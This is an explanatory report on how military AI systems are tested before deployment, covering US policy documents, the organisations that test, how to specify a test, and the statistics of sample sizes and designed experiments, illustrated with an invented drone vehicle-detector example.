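# Testing military AI systems before deployment: which tests can be run and how they are validated

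## What is a pre-deployment test of a military AI system, and who runs it?

In a pre-deployment test of a military AI system, testers record what the system does under known conditions before armed forces rely on it. The systems range from software that finds vehicles in drone video to self-steering boats and language models that summarise intelligence. The United States has a large test establishment and publishes many of its rules, so most of the public material on the subject is American. Britain, NATO and Australia have published less. Classified testing may differ from what the public documents require.

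People often use "tested" to cover testing, evaluation and the decision to field a system. Testing produces data, evaluators judge the data against criteria, and officials weigh that judgment against need, cost and schedule when deciding whether to field the system. In an invented example, testers fly a drone carrying a model trained to spot armoured vehicles over 100 of them at dusk, and it finds 83. An evaluator then compares 83 with the acceptance threshold, the result that the buyer fixed beforehand as a pass. If the threshold was 90, the system has failed. The official who decides on fielding may still send it out, perhaps only for daylight use, because the unit waiting for it has nothing better. That is not improper, but saying only that a system was tested leaves open whether it passed and whether the force fielded it because of the result or despite it.

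A recent American order on counter-drone weapons shows that the final decision to approve a weapon can depend on more than test results. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed the order on September 28, 2026. According to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, commanders should weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the weapon, and officials are to grant interim or conditional approval when testing points to low or manageable risk. Hegseth later issued a corrected copy, as Vincent (2026) reported in November in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so these details need checking against the latest text.

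### Kinds and levels of test

Verification means checking that engineers built a system to its specification, and validation means checking that the system serves its users' purpose. The drone model could pass verification by meeting a written requirement to find 90 percent of armoured vehicles in a set of photographs. It could still fail validation if it can't tell armoured vehicles from the farm machinery on the same roads, which the brigade that ordered it needs but nobody wrote down. Defence documents usually abbreviate the two terms as V&V, or as TEVV when they add test and evaluation.

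A developmental test takes place while engineers are still working on the system. It is meant to find faults and check the system against its specification, so a test that breaks the system can be useful. An operational test checks whether representative soldiers or sailors can do the mission with the equipment under realistic conditions. The Department of Defense's *Operational Test and Evaluation and Live Fire Test and Evaluation* (2024), Instruction 5000.98, sets those conditions for all the American services. Testers must use trained operators and a system representative of what the force will field. The tests must cover the natural environments the system will operate in, including extremes, and the threats and targets it is likely to encounter during its life. The scenarios must be based on how the force plans to fight. Testers use the results to judge effectiveness (whether a unit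 can accomplish its mission) and suitability (whether units can keep the equipment working in service), as well as survivability and lethality where these apply.

Developmental and operational testing overlap more than their definitions suggest. Under the same instruction, operational testers should use as much contractor and developmental data as they can, partly because problems found early are cheaper to fix. They first have to settle a formal scoring process for deciding which data count. That process must include rechecking data they have already accepted, in case a later change to hardware or software has made them invalid. This recheck matters more for an AI system that gets a new version every few weeks than for a truck, because the updates may make all the earlier data unusable. The testers must still run their own initial operational test to cover whatever the earlier data do not.

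Testers also work at different levels, and much confusion comes from assuming that a result at one level holds at another. The lowest level is the model alone, a set of learned parameters that processes stored images on a computer. Testers usually measure its recall, the share of real targets it finds, and its precision, the share of its alarms that are correct. If the images show 100 target vehicles and the model raises 120 alarms, 90 of them correct and each for a different vehicle, its recall is 90 percent and its precision is 75 percent.

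A test also covers the system around the model, including the camera, mount, radio and processor. Engineers often compress a model to fit a small onboard computer, and the compressed model differs slightly from the version that scored well in the laboratory. The Department of Defense's *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which sets American procedure for the operational testing of AI, requires testers to consider the effect of compression and to focus on models as part of the whole system.

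The highest level of testing covers the mission, including the people who use the system. An operator who has sat through forty false alarms in an hour may stop looking at the screen, and measuring the model alone would not reveal this. At this level, the manual's criteria include how well users can predict and interpret what the system does across its operating envelope, which is the stated range of tasks, places, weather, threats and users for which it should work. They also include whether users recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. Mission trials come closest to answering the question a commander cares about, but they are expensive and therefore few, so programs still need the cheaper tests at lower levels.

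### Why learned systems strain older practice

Engineers write the decision logic of conventional software by hand, so a tester can find the code that implements a requirement and choose inputs on either side of each branch. A learned model gets its logic from patterns in training data and has no such branches to inspect. The Department of Defense's manual describes these models as often complex and stochastic (partly random), with strong dependencies on operating conditions that are difficult to anticipate.

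Testers can try only a sample of the inputs a vision model could receive. Even a greyscale image of 100 by 100 pixels, with 256 possible shades for each pixel, can take 256^10,000 forms, a number with about 24,000 digits. Artillery shells are also tested by sampling, but their range changes smoothly with wind and temperature, so engineers can fire a few in well-chosen conditions and estimate the range in others. Vision models are not guaranteed to behave this smoothly. A coat of dust, a new camera or a change to a few pixels can turn a right answer into a wrong one, and a model that performs well at one and three kilometres may still fail at two.

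Versions also change quickly. A supplier can retrain a model in far less time than it takes to organise a field trial. Even retraining on identical data can produce a different model, and the manual requires testers to plan for this. A result therefore applies only to the exact system tested, called the test article, which includes the model version, software, hardware, settings and any stored memory. If any of these changes, the old result is evidence about a similar system rather than the current one.

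### Who tests in the United States

The contractor that builds a system tests it first. The contractor has the engineers, the training data and the earliest access, but it has an interest in the outcome. Government developmental testers, who work for the services and their program offices, then check the contractor's claims and look for other faults. The Under Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering approves the developmental test strategy for some of the largest programs and gives independent advice on others.

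Operational tests are the job of agencies separate from the offices that buy the equipment. These are the Army Test and Evaluation Command (which also does developmental testing), the Navy's Operational Test and Evaluation Force, the Air Force Operational Test and Evaluation Center and the Marine Corps Operational Test and Evaluation Activity. They are separate because a program manager whose success depends on delivering a system is badly placed to judge whether it works.

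Congress added a further check in 1983, when it created the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) in the Pentagon. The director's office chooses programs for an oversight list, approves their operational test plans, monitors the tests and reports independently on the results, but it does not normally run the tests itself. Programs off the list still have to go through operational testing, but without the office's oversight. The list shrank from 265 programs in fiscal 2024 to 173 in fiscal 2025, according to *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), a review by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits for Congress. For AI in particular, the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer also issues guidance on test methods and works with the other offices on common tools.

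This division of labour may not last for drones and other uncrewed systems. Hegseth announced in September 2026 that he wanted a new Autonomous Warfare Command, and planners aim for an initial capability by October 1, 2027 (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* describes a new Pentagon office for developmental testing of such systems and a joint task force for operational testing, training and deployment. A Senate bill would create a similar command with its own operational test authority. If the body that deploys a system also runs its operational test, the test's independence will depend on how the command arranges its staff, which the plans published so far do not specify.

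### Directive 3000.09

American policy on autonomous weapons dates to November 2012, when Deputy Secretary of Defense Ashton Carter issued Directive 3000.09 (Congressional Research Service, 2026). The January 25, 2023 version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (Department of Defense, 2023), defines an autonomous weapon system as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. In a semi-autonomous system, the operator chooses the targets.

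Both kinds must go through rigorous verification and validation and through realistic developmental and operational testing. These are meant to give "sufficient confidence" that the weapon will work as expected against an adversary who adapts and takes countermeasures, that it will finish an engagement within the time and area the commander intended or else break off or get further input from the operator, and that it is robust enough to keep failures rare and their consequences small. The policy section doesn't define "sufficient confidence" numerically. The directive makes the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering responsible for setting minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, so a program can comply with the policy only after someone has set figures for its particular weapon.

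In addition to testing, an autonomous weapon must pass two senior reviews. Before formal development begins, the Under Secretary for Policy, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering and the Vice Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve it. Before fielding, it needs a second approval, with the Under Secretary for Acquisition and Sustainment replacing the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. A modified weapon must go through both reviews again if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected countermeasures differ enough to fall outside the original approval.

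Several classes of weapon are exempt from this senior review but must still be tested. These are semi-autonomous weapons, some non-lethal systems for use against materiel, and operator-supervised systems that defend bases, crewed platforms or deployed uncrewed vehicles against incoming materiel. The directive does not apply at all to cyber capabilities, unarmed platforms, mines or systems that are not weapons.

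That last exclusion is disputed. Software that fuses sensor feeds and proposes targets to a human staff can shape a strike as much as a missile's seeker does, and CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues for treating the whole chain of targeting software as a weapon system in its own right. This would bring more AI under the directive's testing rules. Human Rights Watch (2023) objected that the directive does not bind the Central Intelligence Agency, which has taken part in drone strikes, and that officials can waive the senior review. It wanted waivers to be rare and made public.

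In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), dated June 5, President Trump ordered that the 2023 text be updated within 90 days, by September 3, and reviewed every year after that. Just Security, a law and policy journal, still described the update as pending in late July. There was no sign of a new version in the press by early December, though one may exist. The memorandum also called for standardised TEVV methods for national security AI within 120 days, to be reviewed internally before publication "where appropriate", so the methods could be in use without being public.

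### Manual 5000.101

The directive requires testing, and Manual 5000.101, effective December 9, 2024, explains how to do the operational and live-fire parts for all AI-enabled systems, including those that aren't weapons. Live-fire testing examines how well a system survives attack and how much damage it does; for AI, it includes attacks on the data and the model. Under the manual, program managers must give testers access to training data and model specifications. Test plans must state when and how often developers retrain the models, including during the test, and testers must withhold a set of data from the developer. After fielding, a monitoring plan must detect changes that call for new tests. The manual lists measures such as accuracy, precision and recall and leaves each program to adapt them to its mission, so the pass mark has to come from the program's own requirements.

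The Department of Defense manual focuses on supervised learning, in which a model learns from examples that people have labelled, such as images marked "tank" or "truck". It explicitly excludes reinforcement learning, where a system learns by trial and error from rewards, and generative AI, which includes language models. The department promised to update the manual when test procedures for these techniques mature. Even so, the manual lists "hallucinations", a fault of generative models, among the hazards that test plans must cover. Instruction 5000.98 still applies to a language model that the department acquires as a system, so testers must test it even though the manual gives no procedure for doing so.

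Readers can check the department's directives website to see whether the December 2024 text is still current. NSPM-11 also ordered the department to bring all its relevant policies into line with the new memorandum, and GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2025) had already found that the department's test policies needed updating.

KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a GAO survey of officials on ten military AI projects, which gives some evidence of whether programs follow the written rules. Officials on four of the ten said their project's requirements did not align with the department's "responsible AI" tenets, a set of principles from 2021 that includes verification and monitoring. The sample is small, ten projects out of more than 300, and some were at an early stage. The tenets also come from a memo, which carries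 less force than a directive or an instruction.

### Britain, NATO and Australia

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its rules for AI in JSP 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, the first part of which appeared in November 2024. The directive applies to all of British defence and covers an AI system's life from planning to disposal. Verification and validation is one of several stages, and a senior officer in each defence organisation is answerable for responsible use. NATO adopted six principles of responsible use in 2021, and the one on reliability commits members to testing and assurance within well-defined uses across a system's life. The alliance's revised AI strategy of 2024 added the aim of a shared network for testing, evaluation, verification and validation. Australia's defence science organisation published *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* in 2021, which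 offers a checklist, a risk matrix and a template for a legal and ethical assurance plan. These documents deal more with governance than with test procedure, so a British or Australian tester would still need a separate plan that fixes the conditions, the number of trials and the pass mark.

### Legal reviews as users of test evidence

Lawyers also need test results to review whether a weapon is legal. Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires a state that develops or acquires a new weapon to determine whether international law would forbid its use in some or all circumstances. Britain and Australia are parties to the protocol, and the United States is not, but US policy also requires a legal review of weapons. Under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's General Counsel coordinates on the legality of autonomous systems that come up for senior approval.

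Part of such a review is establishing whether a force can direct the weapon at a specific military objective. For an unguided shell, reviewers can largely answer this from ballistic tables. For a weapon that picks its own targets, the answer depends on how often it mistakes a tractor for an armoured vehicle in the places and weather where the force means to use it, which only testing can measure. Any weakness in the test therefore weakens the review. If the trials took place in a desert, the lawyer has little basis for approving use in a town, and retraining the model may reopen a question that the first review had settled.

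Under the counter-drone memo, as ExecutiveGov describes it, lawyers should finish a weapon review within ten days of receiving the required information, and officials must accept test results that another service or agency has already cleared. Ten days gives lawyers enough time to read a good test report but hardly enough to commission a missing trial, so their judgment of these weapons will rest largely on what the testers chose to measure beforehand.

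## What makes a test concrete and repeatable?

Suppose the contract for a reconnaissance drone contains the requirement "The system shall reliably detect vehicles." Two competent teams could test the same drone against that requirement and reach opposite verdicts. One team flies it over tanks parked on a runway at noon and it detects all of them, while the other flies it over trucks standing under trees in the rain and it detects a third of them. The requirement doesn't specify the types of vehicle, their distance, the lighting or the acceptable number of misses, so each team had to choose these itself.

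Before running a test, testers have to settle nine things: the test article, the operating envelope, the test factors and their levels, the procedure, the oracle, the measure, the acceptance threshold, the sample size and the record. American rules already require much of this for a program as a whole. According to DAU's *Major Capability Acquisition (MCA)*, a guide from the Pentagon's acquisition university, a test master plan must at least give the test objectives and metrics, the criteria for starting and finishing each phase, the data to collect and the resources. Manual 5000.100 (DoD, 2024) adds a "decision support key" that links each acquisition decision to the measures and criteria the system must meet first. But a master plan covers years of work and can satisfy these rules while leaving the details of individual trials for later.

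### The nine parts

Freezing the test article means recording its exact configuration and then changing nothing until the last run is finished. This can be hard to enforce when the supplier's engineers are on site and want to fix problems they see. If they patch the detector on the third day, the runs before and after the patch test different systems, and an average across all the runs isn't a valid result for either one.

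A written operating envelope specifies the conditions in which a system must work. Without one, if a detector misses six tanks in fog, the supplier will say it wasn't designed for fog and the buyer will say that any army has to fight in fog. Within the envelope, testers choose the conditions most likely to matter as test factors and decide which values of each to try, called levels. Skipping this step leaves the test conditions to chance. If all the long-range flights happen to fall on a hazy day, nobody can later separate the effect of range from the effect of haze.

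The procedure sets out who does what, in what order, and when a run is void. Testers need to write the rule on void runs in advance. If they decide afterwards that a missed vehicle "wasn't a fair chance", they can raise the score without feeling that they are cheating.

The oracle is the independent standard for deciding whether an output was right, and a weak one tends to make the system look better than it is. If an analyst sets the standard by noting every vehicle she can see in the drone's own video, a vehicle too faint for either her or the detector to see won't be counted as a miss. Fitting trackers to the vehicles avoids this problem.

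Tests of a detector have to measure false alarms as well as detections, because a detector that flags every object will find every tank. Testers also have to set the acceptance threshold before they see the results. Otherwise, a team that sees a score of 83 percent could decide that it is a pass because the old system scored 70. A perfect score is weak evidence if the test included only two tanks, and the number of runs needed depends on how small a shortfall the test has to catch.

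Finally, the record must be detailed enough for someone outside the original team to rerun the test and check the scoring. If only the final percentage is kept and next year's version of the detector scores five points lower, nobody can tell whether the detector got worse or was tested in worse weather.

### A specification for the drone

The table below turns the sentence in the contract into a test. Its figures are invented, and a real program would take them from the unit that will use the drone. In this example, the unit is a brigade that wants early warning of armour, so the test replaces "vehicles" with "armoured vehicles".

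| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Test article | Detector version 3.2, compressed for the onboard computer; one camera and lens type; one software build; fixed alarm setting; no updates or learning during the trial |
| Operating envelope | Armoured vehicles, parked or moving at up to 40 km/h, on farmland with scattered woods; 1 to 3 km from the camera; daylight and dusk; no fog, snow or heavy rain; no decoys or camouflage |
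| Test factors and levels | Range: 1, 2 or 3 km. Light: midday or dusk (sunset to the end of civil twilight). Concealment: in the open, or up to half hidden by trees. Twelve combinations in all |
| Procedure | Straight passes of six minutes at a set height and speed; range and concealment in random order within each session; crews move the vehicles between passes; testers declare void passes from the flight log before they see the detector's output |
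| Oracle | A satellite-positioning tracker on every target vehicle; a detection is correct if the detector's box on the video covers the tracked position within 10 seconds of the vehicle coming into view |
| Measures | Share of target vehicles detected; false alarms per flight hour |
| Acceptance threshold | At least 90 percent overall (270 of 300), at least 80 percent in every combination (20 of 25), and no more than 2 false alarms per flight hour (80 in 40 hours) |
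| Sample size | 300 passes with one target vehicle each, 25 per combination, and 100 passes over farm machinery and civilian trucks only |
| Record | Raw video, detector output, tracker and flight logs, weather, version identifiers, scoring code, void passes and the reasons for them |

The specified test covers the camera, detector and onboard computer together. It involves no operator, so it can't show whether anyone would act on the alarms.

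Each combination has its own floor because an overall average can hide poor results in particular conditions. Suppose the detector finds all 25 vehicles in ten of the twelve combinations, but only 10 of 25 in each of the two at dusk and a range of 3 km. It would have found 270 of 300 vehicles, exactly 90 percent, and would pass on the overall figure alone, despite missing 60 percent of the vehicles at long range at dusk. The floor is imprecise, though, because with only 25 passes, a score of 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 60 to 90 percent.

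Dusk also limits the schedule. Civil twilight lasts about half an hour at middle latitudes, so one drone can fit in five passes an evening and would need forty evenings to complete the 200 dusk passes. Four drones at separate sites could finish in ten, provided that all four carry the same configuration. DoD's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) calls on testers to work with the people who write requirements so that each requirement is testable in principle and testers can build a viable test program around it. If the brigade can't wait forty evenings, it can drop a level or accept fewer passes, but it should make that change before the trial starts.

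A pass would be stronger evidence for the levels in the table than for those between them. CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, also warns that technical measures may not correlate directly with operational performance, and it considers revising metrics good practice. The threshold for each test can still be fixed if revisions happen between tests. A brigade that finds two false alarms an hour intolerable can demand one in the next trial, but it shouldn't rescore the last trial and present the new score as the original result.

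### Repeating, reproducing and replaying

To repeat the drone test, the same team runs the same specification again with the same equipment. The results will differ a little because the weather and the vehicles' positions will change. Testers need to know the size of that difference to judge whether a gap between two versions of the detector reflects more than the variation between runs.

To reproduce the test, another team follows the written specification at its own site with its own vehicles. This checks both the specification and the drone. For example, the first team may have always parked the vehicles side-on to the camera without recording it. If the second team parks them nose-on and the detection rate drops, the specification should have stated which way the vehicles face. Some fields swap the meanings of "repeat" and "reproduce", so a report should say who reran the test and what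 they changed.

Replaying means feeding the recorded video into the detector on a bench. It is the cheapest way to compare version 3.2 with version 3.3, because both versions process the same 300 passes. Results can still differ slightly between runs, for example when an overheated processor drops frames, but even a hundred replays yield no new information about tanks. Replay is also unsuitable when the system's output changes what happens next. If version 3.3 steers the drone closer whenever its confidence is low, the recording doesn't help because it contains only the view from the old flight path. The same problem arises when an operator reacts to alarms or an enemy reacts to the drone.

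Tests are harder to make concrete and repeatable when testers write their own scoring code for every trial. The Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) runs the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability, which provides software for testing models and addresses reproducibility and traceability. Shared software can make two teams' scoring consistent, but the teams still have to agree on the physical setup, such as where to park the vehicles.

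### Live exercises and benchmarks

A free-play exercise is about as realistic as a test gets short of war. The opposing force moves as it likes, the crews are tired, the radios interfere with each other and there is mud on the lens. These same conditions make the exercise impossible to repeat exactly. The opposing commander remembers what happened last time, and a drone may get only one chance to spot a column at dusk. If it misses the column, range, smoke, mud and an inattentive operator may all have contributed, and testers can't rerun the evening with only the smoke removed. They learn that the failure can happen, but not how often or why.

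A benchmark is a fixed set of labelled test items, such as images, with a fixed scoring rule. Anyone with the files can run it in an hour and should get nearly the same result as the last team. It is repeatable because it leaves out most of what makes an exercise realistic. The images come from past locations and cameras, and the people in them don't react to the detector being tested. Developers who see their scores often enough also start to fit the system to the benchmark, knowingly or not.

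The scripted trial in the table falls between the two, with real air and real vehicles but no opponent. The Department of Defense's AI manual recommends another compromise, combining live equipment with people in simulators and computer-generated forces, partly because this lets testers replicate specific scenarios. The value of this combination depends on the quality of the simulation.

Programs can get more from exercises and benchmarks by using the results of one to improve the other. If the detector fails in an exercise when wood smoke drifts across a valley, testers can make smoke a factor in the next scripted trial and add the recordings to the independent test dataset, which, according to the manual, should grow more comprehensive over time. Scores on the old and new editions of the dataset are not comparable, so testers have to record which edition they used.

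### What American acquisition rules supply

Official guidance for writing a specification like the drone's is scattered across many documents. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (Lugo and Davis, 2026) examines how well those documents serve a team using the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main procedure for buying software in quick increments. Lugo and Davis invented a program called Targeting AI, which combines imagery, radar and signals intelligence and recommends targets to a human operator, and, for comparison, a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They took both through the pathway's planning phase and rated the guidance on five concerns as explicit, partial or absent.

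Testing was the only area rated "explicit" for the targeting program, and that rating relied on supplemental guidance from CDAO. The core instructions require a test strategy and favour automated data collection and reusable test scripts. Lugo and Davis found these instructions less specific on acceptance logic for AI, such as how to set criteria for a system whose output varies, characterise an operating envelope, and evaluate performance when the environment shifts. The CDAO guidance covers these points. For the flight planner, the core instructions were generally enough. Lugo and Davis see a danger that an office unaware of the supplement will test a targeting model as if it were a flight planner, with a narrow set of right-or-wrong checks.

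That supplement consists largely of four test strategy frameworks, which CDAO (2024) announced in May 2024. They cover testing the model, its integration into a system, its fit with human users, and its performance in operations. Three are subtitled "What to Consider in a Test & Evaluation Strategy", and they help a team decide what belongs in its plan. CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, explains in a set of slides that instructions and manuals generally state what is required, while guidebooks explain how to do it. The frameworks are guidance of the second kind, so an office can overlook them without obviously breaking a rule. They also can't include the drone's 90 percent or its two false alarms an hour, because those numbers depend on what one brigade can tolerate.

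In the study, a single analyst did all the rating, and the programs were fictional. A rating of "explicit" means only that the guidance contains something like a direct mandate or a specific content requirement, not that any real office has written a good test. Lugo and Davis fixed their list of documents in November 2025, but it leaves out the test instruction (5000.98) and manuals of December 2024. They relied instead on Instruction 5000.89, although a February 2025 notice to the U.S. Air Force's *Capabilities-Based Test and Evaluation* (2025) states that Instruction 5000.98 had replaced all of the department's policy on operational and live-fire testing.

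This omission makes the core rules seem less complete than they are. The AI manual applies to every acquisition pathway and covers varying model behaviour and withheld test data. The complaint about acceptance criteria is still partly valid, because the manual sets no pass marks.

### Turning principles into measures

The other four concerns, including traceability and human oversight, rated only "partial" for the targeting program. Policy states these areas as principles. The AI manual makes five principles part of operational evaluation (AI should be responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable) and refers readers to a separate toolkit for the specifics. Someone had to decide what "reliable" meant for one drone before it could become a table of nine rows, and other principles are harder to put into such a table.

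A test can capture "robust" fairly well once someone has said what the system must be robust against. For the drone, testers could list dust on the lens, haze, engine vibration and a replacement camera from another batch, set two or three levels of each, and require that the detection rate fall no more than five percentage points below its rate in clean conditions. But a commander who asks for a robust system usually hopes it will cope with surprises, and such a test can only sample disturbances that somebody thought of.

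For the "traceable" principle, testers can measure whether a system's records are complete. They might draw twenty alarms at random from old flight logs and give a team that did not build the system one working day to identify the model version, training data, settings and software build behind each one. To pass, the team would have to trace all twenty. Lugo and Davis found that the rules do not clearly require a record linking these items for each release. Without one, they warn, an office may be unable to tell whether a targeting failure came from a software exploit, poisoned training data or a compromised model. The department's principle also asks that the people involved properly understand the technology. The records test does not measure that, because a complete log can identify the model that mistook a tractor for a tank without explaining why it did.

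The "governable" principle can be divided similarly. One part is the ability to switch off or disengage a system that misbehaves, which is well suited to testing. Testers can send a drone sixty stop commands, some over a weak radio link, and require it to disengage within three seconds every time. The other part is detecting and avoiding unintended consequences. Testers can plant faults and count how many the system or its crew notices, but the result applies only to planted faults, and the faults that matter most in service may be of a kind nobody knew to plant.

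The hardest phrase to turn into a test is in Directive 3000.09, which requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Testers can measure several related things. They can time the interval between a recommendation and the operator's last chance to refuse it. They can insert forty wrong targets into a day's work and count how many the operator rejects, or pause the session and ask the operator what the system is about to do. Manual 5000.100 similarly lists workload, situational awareness and "capacity for responsible use" among the things a test strategy should measure, but it leaves the details to other guidance.

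None of this provides an oracle for "appropriate". Suppose operators had eight seconds and rejected 28 of the 40 wrong targets. Eight seconds may be generous for a system that defends a ship against incoming missiles, but indefensible for a strike on a building in a town. The same data support both views because the disagreement is about law and policy. A program could write "at least eight seconds" into its specification. That requirement would be testable and the test repeatable, but an operator who waited eight seconds and then approved every recommendation without looking would pass. Lugo and Davis found no fixed point in the pathway's core instruction at which anyone must verify that meaningful oversight is technically possible before development begins in earnest. A review at such a point could at least require a named official to explain why eight seconds is enough for this weapon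 and to record the reasons alongside the measurements.

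## How many trials does a test need?

The number of trials depends on the claim the test must support. A system that fails one time in five would still succeed ten times in a row about 11 percent of the time, so ten successes in ten attempts don't rule out a failure rate that high. Testers therefore start with a claim, such as "this detector finds at least 95 percent of vehicles", decide how much risk of a wrong pass they can accept, and calculate the number of trials from those two figures.

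### Trials without a failure

Suppose a system succeeds in a fraction R of trials and no trial affects another. The chance that it succeeds n times in a row is R^n. A tester who wants at most a 5 percent chance of passing a system whose true success rate is only R needs R^n to be 0.05 or less. Taking logarithms gives

n = ln(0.05) / ln(R), rounded up.

For a success rate of 95 percent, the formula gives 58.4, so the system must complete 59 trials without a failure. A claim of 99 percent requires 299 trials, and 99.9 percent requires 2,995. Dividing 3 by the allowed failure rate gives approximately the same numbers. Testers call this standard "95 percent confidence", meaning that a system whose true success rate is at or below the claimed rate would pass no more than one time in twenty. It doesn't mean that a system that passes has a 95 percent chance of meeting the claimed rate.

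The same formula applies to a short run of successes. In August 2020, the Pentagon's research agency DARPA held the AlphaDogfight Trials, in which software from Heron Systems won all five simulated dogfights against an experienced F-16 pilot. With 95 percent confidence, five wins out of five show only that the software would beat this pilot at least about 55 percent of the time. Even this assumes that the fights were independent, although the same pilot flew all five.

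If the test plan allows one failure, the chance of a wrong pass is the chance of no failures plus the chance of exactly one:

R^n + n(1 − R)R^(n−1).

For a rate of 95 percent, this sum first drops below 0.05 at 93 trials, so allowing one failure requires 34 more trials. The longer test is less likely to fail a good system. Under the 59-trial plan, a detector that succeeds 99 percent of the time has a 45 percent chance of failing the test, because one miss fails it. Under all three plans in the table below, a 95 percent system has less than a 5 percent chance of passing.

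| Failures allowed | Trials | Chance that a 99 percent system passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 55% |
| 1 | 93 | 76% |
| 2 | 124 | 87% |

A score equal to the required rate is weaker evidence than it looks. The overall pass mark in the drone specification is 270 of 300 vehicles, and a detector with a true rate of exactly 90 percent would reach it about half the time. A brigade that wanted 95 percent confidence that the true rate is at least 90 percent would have to require 279.

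### Why video frames are not independent trials

Suppose a drone makes 20 passes over a tank, and testers score its detector on 100 video frames from each pass. They have 2,000 results, but neighbouring frames show the same tank from almost the same angle in the same light. If the detector misses the tank in one frame, it will probably miss it in the next.

Statisticians correct for this with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of frames in each pass and r is the correlation between them. With 100 frames per pass and a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 99 × 0.5, or 50.5. Dividing 2,000 by 50.5 gives about 40, so the 2,000 frames provide roughly as much information as 40 independent trials. If the detector scored 90 percent, the margin of error would be about 9 percentage points either way. Counting every frame as an independent trial would incorrectly give a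 margin of 1.3 points.

Scoring 200 frames from each pass instead of 100 would leave the equivalent number of independent frames at about 40. Flying another 20 passes would double it to about 80. Readers can therefore learn little from a supplier's claim of "tested on two million frames" unless the supplier also gives the number of separate flights, places and vehicles.

Passes can also be correlated, for example when they are flown on the same evening in the same weather. So can repeated runs of a language model on the same task. Testers can estimate the correlation from their data by comparing how much results vary between evenings or tasks with how much they vary within each one.

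### Designed experiments

Fifty-nine successful passes over a runway at noon support a claim only about performance over that runway at noon. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) points out that repeating a test under one condition measures how variable the system is under that condition, but doesn't characterise its performance under others. The guidebook estimates that weather, terrain, clutter, threats and friendly forces could easily combine into billions or trillions of situations for an autonomous system. Testers can try only a few of these, so they have to choose them carefully.

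In a designed experiment, testers vary several factors together according to a plan. For example, a test of a vehicle detector might have two factors with two levels each: range (1 or 3 km) and light (midday or dusk). Suppose the detector finds 96 percent of vehicles at 1 km at midday, 92 percent at 3 km at midday, and 94 percent at 1 km at dusk. A team that changes one factor at a time would stop there, add the two small losses, and expect about 90 percent at 3 km at dusk. If the true figure is 60 percent, the team has missed an interaction, which is an effect of one factor that depends on the level of another. A plan that includes all four combinations would reveal it.

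The full plan also gives testers more information from each flight. With 100 passes spread evenly over the four combinations, they can compare 50 near passes with 50 far ones, and then use the same 100 to compare 50 midday passes with 50 dusk ones.

The number of passes determines the experiment's power, its chance of detecting a difference of a given size if it exists. To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a drop from 90 to 60 percent, with the usual 5 percent limit on false alarms, testers need about 32 independent passes in each condition. For a drop from 90 to 80 percent, they need about 200. Someone therefore needs to decide the smallest loss that would matter to the mission before testers can judge whether the experiment is large enough. An experiment with too few passes often finds "no significant difference", which readers can easily mistake for evidence that the system performs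 equally well in both conditions.

Testers randomise the order of the runs so that other changes during the trial, such as dust building up on the lens, aren't mistaken for the effect of a factor being tested. *Test and Evaluation Methods for Middle-Tier Acquisition (MTA)* (Freeman and Kerr, 2023) lists randomisation alongside replication and blocking. Replication means running the same condition more than once. Blocking means grouping similar runs, for example by day, and comparing results within each group. Randomisation is limited in the field because dusk comes only once a day. Two hundred dusk passes flown on ten evenings provide many comparisons of range but sample the weather of only ten evenings.

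Military testers already know these methods. DOT&E's *Appendices to the Test Science Roadmap* (2013) contained tutorials on power calculations and examples of designed experiments from air warfare. According to the Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook, the department's regulations require "scientific test and analysis techniques". The guidebook lists designed experiments, sequential testing and Bayesian statistics among them.

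Testers usually fit a smooth curve through the conditions they tried and use it to estimate performance in between. DoD's guidebook on AI-enabled systems warns that this method tends to overestimate how predictable learned models are, because they don't always behave smoothly. It says designed experiments may describe average performance but recommends a separate search for the worst cases.

### Covering combinations

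The number of combinations grows quickly as testers add factors. Suppose they choose eight for the drone: range, light, concealment, vehicle type, vehicle heading, flying height, ground cover and haze. With three levels each, there are 3^8, or 6,561, combinations. Combinatorial testing usually requires only that every pair of levels from any two factors appear together in at least one test. Eight factors make 28 pairs of factors, each with nine pairs of levels, so there are 252 level pairs to cover. Each test covers 28 of them.

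Fifteen tests are enough to cover every pair of levels across eight factors with three levels each. Nine tests can cover every pair among the first four factors. In those same nine tests, the fifth factor always copies the first, the sixth copies the second, and so on. This misses only the pairs in which a factor and its copy have different levels. Six more tests cover these by setting the first four factors to one level and the last four to another, with one test for each ordered pair of different levels.

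Smaller sets may exist. The smallest possible size is generally unknown, according to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), an American government laboratory that publishes tables of ready-made sets. The saving grows with the number of factors and levels. For example, 20 factors at five levels each make about 95 trillion combinations, but 45 tests can cover every pair.

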